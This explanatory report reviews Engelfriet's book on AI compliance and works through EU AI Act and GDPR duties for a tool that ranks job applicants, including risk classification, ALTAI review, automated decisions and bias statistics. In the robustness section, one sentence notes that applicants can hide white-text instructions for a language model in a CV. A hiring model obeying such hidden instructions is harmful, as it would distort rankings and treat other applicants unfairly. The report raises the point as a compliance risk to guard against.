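# Arnoud Engelfriet's book AI and Algorithms: Mastering Legal and Ethical Compliance

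## What the book contains and whom it is for

*AI and Algorithms: Mastering Legal and Ethical Compliance* is an English-language handbook on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems comply with European law and ethics guidelines. Its author, Arnoud Engelfriet, is a Dutch IT lawyer and a partner at the Amsterdam legal services firm ICTRecht. The firm first published the book in January 2024 and published a full revision, with Machiel Takens as co-author, in October 2025. The book is also the textbook for a course that ICTRecht sells to future AI compliance officers, which probably explains much of how it is arranged.

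### Author and editions

Engelfriet is a computer scientist and a lawyer. According to his ICTRecht staff profile, *Arnoud Engelfriet*, he has worked in computing and law since 1993, spent ten years as intellectual property counsel at the electronics company Philips, and holds the titles of Dutch and European patent attorney. He is now ICTRecht's chief knowledge officer and leads its training arm, where he started the Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO) course, which uses the book as study material. He is also the course's main lecturer, according to the biography that the American publisher, Technics Publications, prints with *AI and Algorithms*. Before the book was published, he discussed his experience of auditing predictive hiring tools in Rocket-Hire's podcast *The Future Awaits! Navigating Global AI Ethics and Governance with Arnoud Engelfriet*.

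According to ICTRecht's profile *Machiel Takens*, Takens is a business development manager responsible for all the firm's AI services to clients. Takens also advises on AI, IT contracts and privacy, and has experience as a data protection officer.

ICTRecht published the original edition of Engelfriet's *AI and Algorithms* on 2 January 2024, and Technics published an American printing on 1 May 2024. The revised edition came out on 21 October 2025, according to the Dutch bookseller Wristers.

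| Edition | Publisher | Date | Pages | ISBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | ICTRecht (imprint Ius Mentis) | 2 January 2024 | 350 | 9789083095776 |
| First edition, American printing | Technics Publications | 1 May 2024 | 268 | 9781634624565 |
| Revised edition, with Takens | ICTRecht (imprint Ius Mentis) | 21 October 2025 | 301 | 9789083567822 |

Page counts are a poor guide to how much text each version contains. The first edition, published in the Netherlands, has 350 pages, while the American printing has 268 larger pages, measuring 10 by 8 inches. The titles are nearly identical, and Wristers lists the revised edition as a "1e druk" (first printing), so the ISBN is the safest way to tell the versions apart.

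Both 2024 printings of the book predate the final text of the AI Act, the law they explain. EU negotiators reached an informal deal on the Act on 9 December 2023, less than four weeks before the book came out. According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the legislators signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette, on 12 July. Anyone who relies on a 2024 copy risks a problem Engelfriet described in an interview for TechTarget's *What business leaders should know about EU AI Act compliance*, where he said he saw people struggling because they worked with earlier drafts of the Act.

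### The two laws and the ethics guidelines

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, allows high-risk systems only if they meet detailed requirements, and places few or no duties on most others. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *AI act* classes the law as product safety regulation, with most of its rules aimed at AI systems and their developers. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. A company that builds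 and sells a tool for screening job applications is its provider, and an employer who uses the tool to screen applicants is a deployer. The EU has already amended the Act once. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, postponing deadlines for high-risk systems and adding new prohibitions. The revised edition of the book appeared nine months before that, so even this edition needs checking against the current law.

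The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, or AVG in Dutch) has applied since May 2018. It governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, and it covers many AI systems because they take in or produce such data. The textbook *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* gives the example of a system that infers from facts about a person whether a business should hire them. An employer with such a system must comply with the GDPR when handling applicants' data and with the AI Act when using the system, and complying with one does not ensure compliance with the other. Software that looks for cracks in turbine blades, by contrast, may involve no personal data and still fall under the AI Act. Engelfriet told TechTarget, speaking of people who come to the field from privacy work, that "AI compliance is more than data protection."

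The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group appointed by the European Commission, presented the Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group set out seven requirements for it, ranging from human agency and oversight to accountability. In July 2020 it added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that organisations use to assess their own systems against the seven requirements. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The Guidelines are not law, but legislators later gave them a modest place in the preamble to the AI Act. The preamble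 describes the seven principles as non-binding and makes them a basis for codes of conduct (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 27*). The Guidelines and ALTAI are easy to confuse, and ICTRecht's brochure *Certified AI Compliance Officer (CAICO) Course* puts the abbreviation ALTAI in brackets after the name of the Guidelines.

### The ten chapters

The contents list of the first edition follows the Guidelines closely.

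| Chapter | Subject | Topics in the contents list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI landscape | History of AI, the call for ethics and regulation, definitions, the future |
| 2 | The AI Act | Background, risk levels, the role of the Guidelines and ALTAI, regulation worldwide |
| 3 | Human agency and oversight | People's role from design to execution, effects on autonomy, oversight mechanisms |
| 4 | Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
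| 5 | Privacy and data governance | Data protection law, data quality, automated decisions under the GDPR |
| 6 | Transparency | Openness about data, systems and business models, explaining decisions, conformity assessments |
| 7 | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Forms of bias, detecting and reducing it, accessibility, involving stakeholders |
| 8 | Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainable Development Goals, carbon footprint, social impact assessments, democracy |
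| 9 | Accountability | Accountability mechanisms, auditability, redress |
| 10 | Bringing it together | Compliance and enforcement, ALTAI as a checklist, how ethics and law keep changing |

Chapters 3 to 9 cover the seven requirements in the same order as AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the online version of ALTAI. A team filling in the questionnaire can turn to chapter 7 when it reaches the questions on bias. This arrangement also puts law and ethics together under the same subject. Chapter 5, for instance, has a section on data protection law next to one on good practice in data quality. This fits Engelfriet's position in the Rocket-Hire podcast that AI must be both lawful and ethical. The arrangement probably suits beginners as well, who can start from a plain question, such as whether a person can step in and stop the system, before they know any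 article numbers.

A drawback of the book's plan is that it doesn't follow the order of the AI Act. Someone's duties under the Act depend on the system's risk class and on whether they are its provider or its deployer, but no chapter or section heading in the first edition contains the word "provider" or "deployer".

The company's screening tool would normally count as high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job. Before selling it, the provider must, among other things, manage its risks and the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity, and complete a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Going by the headings, chapter 3 covers oversight, chapter 4 accuracy and security, chapter 5 data, and chapter 6 conformity assessment. The employer who buys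 the tool has fewer duties, such as following the instructions for use and assigning competent people to oversee it, but will also have to look in several places. The oddest placement is that of conformity assessment, which Engelfriet treats as a "transparency tool". A reader who knows it as the last step before a product goes on sale might not think to look for it in chapter 6.

A good index or summary table in the book could make up for some of this. Without one, the practical approach is to list the Act's duties for one system and one role, then use the chapters to find out how to carry out each duty.

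Readers may also mistake advice for obligation. The contents list puts the carbon footprint of AI (chapter 8) on the same level as automated decision-making under the GDPR (chapter 5). But breaking the GDPR's rules on such decisions can lead to a fine, while the AI Act leaves environmental impact largely to voluntary codes. Readers therefore have to work out whether each "should" in the book comes from a law or from the Guidelines.

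### Readers and the CAICO course

ICTRecht addressed its description of the first edition to legal professionals, compliance officers and AI product managers, and set three learning goals. Readers should learn to analyse the AI Act and the Guidelines and see how their parts relate, to apply both when they design, deploy or oversee AI systems, and to assess accountability mechanisms well enough to make informed decisions about design and implementation. The chapter plan clearly serves the first goal. Most buyers will care about the second, but a contents list cannot show whether Engelfriet achieves it.

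The description of the revised edition at Wristers is more practical in tone and lists flowcharts and checklists among the book's features. It also adds machine-learning engineers, policy makers, and people preparing for CAICO or for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to the intended audience.

The book's users include people taking the course, which requires no prior knowledge and which ICTRecht offers to lawyers, privacy officers, auditors, developers and project managers, among others. Engelfriet told TechTarget that many participants work in data, privacy and risk. According to ICTRecht's *About the course*, more than 1,400 people have trained as CAICOs. Utrecht University uses the qualification, and its *AI Compliance* has a section on the CAICOs for its faculties.

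Participants work through online modules, attend three training days and sit a multiple-choice exam. The exam covers the whole book, the webinars and the online modules. Candidates may consult the book but not AI tools. The training days regroup the seven requirements. The first day covers transparency and human oversight (chapters 3 and 6 of the first edition), the second covers robustness, safety and accountability (chapters 4 and 9), and the third covers data governance, diversity and society (chapters 5, 7 and 8).

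ICTRecht states that the book was "written specifically for this program" and that it turns ALTAI into practical tools. TechTarget instead says that ICTRecht created the course to complement the book. The firm's Dutch brochure, *Opleiding tot AI Compliance Officer* (2023), refers to an earlier ICTRecht course on AI compliance and governance in practice.

ICTRecht sells both the book, for €49.95, and the course, for €3,700 before VAT with the book included. It also sells legal advice on AI compliance. The CCLTE, an outside foundation that ICTRecht calls independent, developed the course's content and learning objectives with experts from the field. This provides some check on the course, but not on the book. The course's 1,400 graduates and the average rating of 8 out of 10 that ICTRecht reports for 2025 are weak evidence about the book, since participants receive it as part of the fee.

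The full text is not freely available, but buyers can read the first edition's contents list, the publishers' descriptions of both editions, interviews with Engelfriet, and an excerpt from chapter 2, which TechTarget offers alongside its interview. The excerpt covers the Act's definitions, risk tiers and related laws. The description of the revised edition lists topics and tools but no chapters, so the chapter numbers given here may not match it. No independent reviews of either edition have turned up, and neither Wristers nor Books-A-Million shows any reader ratings. The only assessments found so far of how clear or accurate the explanations are come from the book's author and sellers.

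## Classifying an AI system under the EU AI Act

### What chapter 2 covers

Chapter 2 of *AI and Algorithms*, "Unraveling the European AI Act", sorts AI systems into unacceptable, high and low risk. Neither Engelfriet's contents list nor TechTarget's description of the excerpt it published from the chapter mentions general-purpose AI models, exceptions to high-risk status or fines. Negotiators settled the rules on all three late in the negotiations, so the current text of the Act is a safer source for them and for the tests for each risk class.

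The Irish law firm A&L Goodbody's *EU AI Act Overview* starts with whether the organisation has an "AI system", then covers what role the organisation plays, before turning to the risk class.

### AI system and role

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* reproduces the legal definition of an AI system, in which the most important word is "infers". Software that only applies rules written by people does not count. A form that an employer programs to reject everyone without a driving licence is therefore not an AI system, but a program that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer is one. It remains one even if it stopped learning before the vendor sold it, because under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

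The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system leave some cases unclear. According to Conclusion's *A closer look at the EU AI Act*, the guidelines focus mostly on the technique that produces the output and don't really explain why the difference between explicit and implicit objectives matters. An organisation that decides its software falls outside the Act should therefore write down its reasons.

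The second question is whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer. The answer can differ between systems, since a bank may be the provider of a tool it built and the deployer of one it bought. It can also change after the purchase. The law firm Freshfields expects employers to be deployers in most cases, but points to Article 25, under which a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

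An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may fall under the last rule, and would then have a provider's duties even though it built nothing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the chatbot's original provider to help by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and giving access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, so the employer should read the chatbot's terms first.

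### Prohibited uses

Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Old summaries can misstate these bans. For example, the University of Twente's overview of the risk classes lists "social scoring by governments" as a banned use, which matches the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final Act also bans social scoring by private companies.

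Two more prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rules by selling a system for that purpose. Even the provider of an ordinary image generator breaks them if the design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system for that purpose.

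### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route (Annex I) covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product must be assessed by an outside body. The use route (Annex III) covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart*, 2025). *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, calls the intended purpose a decisive factor. For example, the same ranking software can be high-risk when it sorts job applicants but not when it sorts warehouse stock.

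The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, performance or non-safety quality control is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that checks machine parts for cosmetic flaws is not a safety component, but software that checks them for cracks is if a missed crack could injure someone. The amendment also removed machinery from most of the Act's direct rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

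For classification by use, Annex III lists particular high-risk uses within each area. A common error is to treat the whole area as high-risk. In employment, the listed uses are recruitment and selection, decisions on matters such as promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring staff. An AI tool that books interview rooms is used in recruitment but does not select anyone.

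The opposite error is to claim an exception too easily. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it carries out a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment. A tool that materially influences a hiring decision does not qualify, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. The exception also never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database. The amendment shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

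### Transparency duties and general-purpose models

Under Article 50, people must be able to know that they are dealing with a chatbot, providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. A high-risk system that chats with applicants must meet these transparency duties as well as the high-risk rules, so the many summaries that present the duties as a separate class below high-risk can mislead.

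*Risk levels of AI systems*, by the Austrian regulator RTR, lists four levels: unacceptable, high, low and minimal. The heading in Engelfriet's first edition lists three. The difference matters little as long as the reader knows that some "low-risk" systems still carry transparency duties. Providers and deployers of any AI system must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, the knowledge needed to work with AI sensibly.

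General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fall outside these risk levels, and RTR treats them as a special case. Their providers' duties include documenting the model, informing companies that build on it, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties. An employer that uses a chatbot does not take on these duties but must still classify the system. The revised edition covers the "implications of using GPAI systems", according to its description at Wristers.

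### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

As an example that is not from the book, an employer might buy a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on past applications, so it infers its rankings and counts as an AI system. The vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Ranking applicants is not a prohibited practice, but inferring their emotions from video interviews would be, because the Commission's guidelines apply the workplace ban to recruitment.

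The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The University of Twente's overview names CV-sorting software as an example. The exception does not apply, because ranking people based on their personal data is profiling.

Besides meeting the technical requirements, the vendor must run a quality management system, write instructions for use, register the tool, monitor how it performs after the sale and report serious incidents. The vendor may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside body.

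According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, deployers must not only follow the instructions and oversee the tool but also check that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system and keep its logs. Under the Act, the employer has to check only the data it controls and must keep the logs for at least six months. It must also inform workers' representatives and affected staff before using the tool at work, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Freshfields notes that rejected applicants may have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision. Data protection and bias testing require further work.

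Article 27 requires some deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment of how the system could affect people's rights. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A municipality would have to make the assessment before using this tool to rank applicants, but a supermarket chain normally would not. A&O Shearman also lists the assessment, but as though every deployer had to make one.

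### What applies in December 2026

Most of the duties in this example do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The dates in the table come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the amendment.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
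| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions, AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) per country |
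| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The National Law Review warns companies against reading the postponement as a broad pause. In December 2026 the employer must already support its staff's AI literacy and avoid prohibited functions such as emotion recognition, and the vendor must make clear to applicants when they are talking to a chatbot. The GDPR and discrimination law also apply.

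The postponement can also exempt some systems sold after the new date. If a vendor lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system on the market before that date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer who buys the ranking tool in 2028 should therefore ask when the vendor first sold it and what has changed since.

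### Checking a 2024 copy of the book

The member states' representatives voted on the final compromise text on 2 February 2024, according to *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Friedl and Gil Gasiola, 2024). ICTRecht had published the book a month earlier, and readers with a 2024 copy can use a few points to recognise passages that follow an early draft.

| Point | Commission's 2021 proposal | Act as adopted in 2024 | Act in December 2026 |
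|---|---|---|---|
| Name for an organisation that uses AI | User | Deployer | Deployer |
| Exception for harmless uses in Annex III | None | Article 6(3) | Kept, with simpler registration |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Duties for their providers | Duties for their providers |
| Highest fine | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| AI literacy | No duty | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support it |
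| Start of duties for hiring tools | 24 months after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The highest fine is for prohibited practices. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If a book gives €40 million as the maximum, the figure comes from the European Parliament's 2023 position. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is convenient for checking the current wording of any article because it shows added text in green and deleted text in red.

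### Innovation, sandboxes and the protection of rights

Engelfriet told TechTarget that compliance and innovation "have always been somewhat at odds". He expects AI development under the Act to be slower than before but "a little safer". He does not expect the Act to end AI innovation, since its tiers leave room to fit the compliance work to the case. The article *The Regulation of AI* describes a sharper conflict, treating human rights protection and the promotion of innovation as in many respects mutually exclusive if regulators enforce the law effectively. It also finds the Act too rigid "at first glance".

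TechTarget's example of the Act's flexibility is the regulatory sandbox, where companies can build and test a system before it goes into production. The company and the authority must agree on a plan, which may include supervised tests in real-world conditions. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. This is an advantage for a small developer unsure how to comply. However, the amendment gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to have a sandbox running, so some countries may not have one yet.

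Engelfriet made his forecast about innovation before most of the Act applied. In the 2026 amendment, the legislators wrote that the compliance burden had been "heavier than expected". They blamed delays with standards and authorities more than the rules. This does not refute his forecast, but it suggests that risk tiers alone do not keep compliance manageable.

The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, have the opposite worry, that the Act protects people too little. They argue that it leaves crucial regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) helps explain this reliance on providers by tracing the Act's core to Europe's product safety regime, in which manufacturers commonly check their own products. But it is harder to test whether a ranking treats applicants fairly than whether a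 toaster overheats. The vendor of the ranking tool judges its own conformity, and a vendor that claims the exception also makes the initial decision that its product is not high-risk. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and complain to an authority, but the Act gives no right to compensation.

The best reply is that applicants can already bring claims under the GDPR and discrimination law, and the Act should make such claims easier to prove by forcing vendors and employers to keep records. Authorities can demand a vendor's reasons for claiming the exception, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through those authorities. But these safeguards depend on authorities having enough staff to investigate and on applicants suspecting that something went wrong. They are weaker still until December 2027, because vendors of hiring tools do not have to keep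 most of those records before then.

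## Checking a system against the ethics requirements and the GDPR

### Chapters 3 to 9 as a review procedure

Once readers know a system's risk class and the organisation's role, they can use chapters 3 to 9 of *AI and Algorithms* as a review procedure, taking the questions from ALTAI. For each answer, they should also note which law requires it, or that it is voluntary.

ALTAI's labels are no longer enough to show what the law requires. AI HLEG lists a "clear distinction between legal obligations and recommendations" among the improvements that followed the pilot, but ALTAI dates from July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Some of its recommendations, such as keeping logs, have since become duties for high-risk systems. TechTarget further blurs the distinction by tracing the term "trustworthy AI" to a first draft of the AI Act in 2019. The term comes from that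 year's Guidelines, and there was no draft of the Act that year.

The questions in the table come from Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by lawyers at Covington. The last column lists the main duties for a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

| Chapter and topics | Example of a question in ALTAI | Main binding duties |
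|---|---|---|
| 3. People's role, autonomy, oversight | Could people be unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system? | AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 50; GDPR Article 22 |
| 4. Attacks, fallback plans, accuracy | Is there a procedure for results with a low confidence score? | AI Act Articles 9 and 15; GDPR Article 32 |
| 5. Data protection, data quality, automated decisions | Does the system allow for the rights to object and to be forgotten? | Most of the GDPR; AI Act Article 10 |
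| 6. Openness, explanation, conformity assessment | Does the organisation explain the system's decisions to users? | GDPR Articles 13 to 15; AI Act Articles 11, 13, 26, 43 and 86 |
| 7. Bias, accessibility, stakeholders | Can people report bias or poor performance? | Equal treatment law; AI Act Articles 10 and 16 |
| 8. Environment, social impact, democracy | How much energy does the system use? Could staff lose skills? | Almost none |
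| 9. Accountability, audits, redress | Can independent third parties audit the system? | GDPR Articles 5, 77 and 82; AI Act Articles 12, 17 and 85 |

A team should fill in the list. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends including developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. For the ranking tool, the team should therefore include at least one recruiter.

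Engelfriet told TechTarget that ALTAI is generic enough for any industry but will probably need adapting to each organisation. The expert group also lets organisations add and drop questions, though they must still meet any legal duty behind a question they drop. A team reviewing a hiring tool might drop the questions on children's rights, but a supermarket chain that hires sixteen-year-olds should keep them.

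Inside Privacy notes that the expert group recommends starting with a fundamental rights impact assessment. This assessment is voluntary and separate from the one of the same name that Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out.

### Oversight and robustness (chapters 3 and 4)

ALTAI distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who can intervene in every decision, one "on the loop", who monitors the system as it runs, and one "in command", who decides whether and when to use it. An employer may claim to have a human in the loop when it only has one on the loop. The reviewer should watch a recruiter at work and record what the screen shows, how long each application gets and whether the recruiter can change the ranking. The AI Act requires the vendor to design the tool so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

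For chapter 4, the reviewer has to ask what the vendor's accuracy figure measures. A tool can predict very accurately whom past recruiters would have picked without predicting who does the job well. This kind of tool also has its own security risk, since an applicant can hide instructions to a language model in white text on a CV. Another question in ALTAI is whether the organisation can tell when a change to the system calls for a new review. Vendors update such tools often, so the employer's contract should require notice of updates.

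### Lawful basis and impact assessment (chapter 5)

Chapter 5 starts with privacy and data protection law, where the roles differ from those in the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a "controller" decides why and how to process personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. An employer that uses a tool to rank applicants is a controller. The vendor is usually a processor if it runs the tool on the employer's instructions, but it becomes a controller for any applicant data it reuses to improve its product. The vendor has most of the duties for this tool under the AI Act, while the employer has most of them under the GDPR.

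Every use of personal data needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent, the best known, is usually a poor choice in hiring because applicants do not consent freely if they fear that refusing will lose them the job. A private employer is more likely to rely on its legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the applicants' interests must not outweigh it. In *KNLTB* (October 2024), a case about a tennis association that passed members' data to sponsors for payment, the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a commercial interest can qualify but required the processing to be strictly necessary. An employer would find it much easier to argue that it needs a ranking tool with 5,000 applicants than with twelve.

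Training the tool is a separate purpose. People sent in the old applications the vendor used to get a job, not to help develop software, so the vendor needs a lawful basis for that use too. In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful. The Board expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to appropriately assess how the developer trained it, and a one-line assurance from the vendor is probably not enough.

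Some vendors will answer that they receive only coded data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The ruling will seldom cover CVs, because they contain enough detail to identify most people. Even when it does, the employer must still tell applicants who receives their data.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. A tool that scores applicants will nearly always need one, since it evaluates people systematically and can keep them from getting a job. The supermarket chain must therefore make this assessment even though it does not have to make the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment. The employer describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies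 the risks to applicants and sets out measures against them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before starting.

### Data quality

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Article 10 of the AI Act also requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Accurate records alone do not meet this standard. If an employer preferred men for twenty years, a hiring tool trained on its records may learn to prefer men even if every record is correct. The Australian government's guidance *4. Fairness* gives a similar example of a screening tool that learns from past discrimination.

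The GDPR also limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A vendor may want more data to make its training set representative, but that does not entitle it to every field in an application. The reviewer should ask the vendor to justify each field, starting with those that have no obvious link to the job, such as photographs and home addresses.

### Automated decisions (chapter 5)

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.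 Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

Most employers will reply that a recruiter makes the final decision. The Court of Justice made this defence harder in *SCHUFA* (7 December 2023). It held that a German credit agency's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. If recruiters invite only the top twenty applicants in a ranking, the same reasoning may well apply to the ranking. The Court ruled less than four weeks before the book's first edition came out, so chapter 5 in 2024 copies may not take account of the ruling.

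*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. An employer can test itself on the same points. If its recruiters have handled 2,000 rankings and never moved anyone up or down, it will find it hard to argue that they were making the decisions.

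Article 22 may change, since the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that they would replace a general ban on solely automated decisions with easier rules. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to past workplace cases and found that Uber would have been in a stronger position. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, keeps the proposed change on contracts, but also the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

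The campaign group noyb is more worried about another clause. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the text that the member states approved in October would almost automatically treat companies' use of personal data for AI as a legitimate interest. That would help vendors more than employers, because it would settle much of the argument about training data. None of this is law yet, and talks between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A review in December 2026 should therefore use the existing Article 22.

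### Transparency and trust (chapter 6)

Many of ALTAI's transparency questions concern whether an organisation can trace and explain what its system did. The GDPR already gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

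The employer using the ranking tool needs to be able to tell a rejected applicant which data affected the result and how. It can do that only if the vendor supplies the information, so it should ask before signing the contract.

Engelfriet doubts that explaining a system is always enough. In the Rocket-Hire podcast he said that people will at some point have to trust those who made the system, and he told TechTarget that "you can only trust the designers and the operators", not the machine. This is a sensible view of responsibility, and it matches the AI Act, which puts duties on providers and deployers. But the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an employer cannot offer its trust in a vendor as evidence. The podcast's host, Charles Handler, gave more practical advice when he said that organisations should study locally what their tools are doing.

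### Testing the hiring tool for bias (chapter 7)

As Engelfriet remarks, AI compliance is more than data protection. An employer can have a lawful basis, a sound impact assessment and recruiters who make the decisions themselves, and still shortlist far fewer women than men.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 men and 150 women apply through the ranking tool. The employer shortlists 60 men (30%) and 27 women (18%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a selection ratio of 0.6. At the men's rate, the employer would have shortlisted 45 women, 18 more than it did.

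The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If men and women were equally likely to be selected, only about one in a hundred such samples would show a gap at least this large. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.4 to 0.9.

But the figures do not show that the tool caused the gap, or that anyone broke the law. The applicants may, for example, have applied for two different vacancies:

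| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Vacancy B | 10 of 100 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Both together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 27 of 150 (18%) |

Within each vacancy, men and women do equally well. The overall gap arises because most of the women applied for the job with fewer places on the shortlist. That would make the ranking a less likely cause, but it would not fully clear the employer, who should still ask why so few women applied for vacancy A. If the gap persisted within each vacancy, the tool would be a much more likely cause.

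Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a minimum for such ratios. The figure of 0.8 often cited for hiring tools comes from American federal guidelines of 1978 and is only a rule of thumb even there. Under EU equal treatment law, an apparently neutral practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. A ratio of 0.6 could help a claimant establish such facts, but an employer could still lose a case with a ratio of 0.85.

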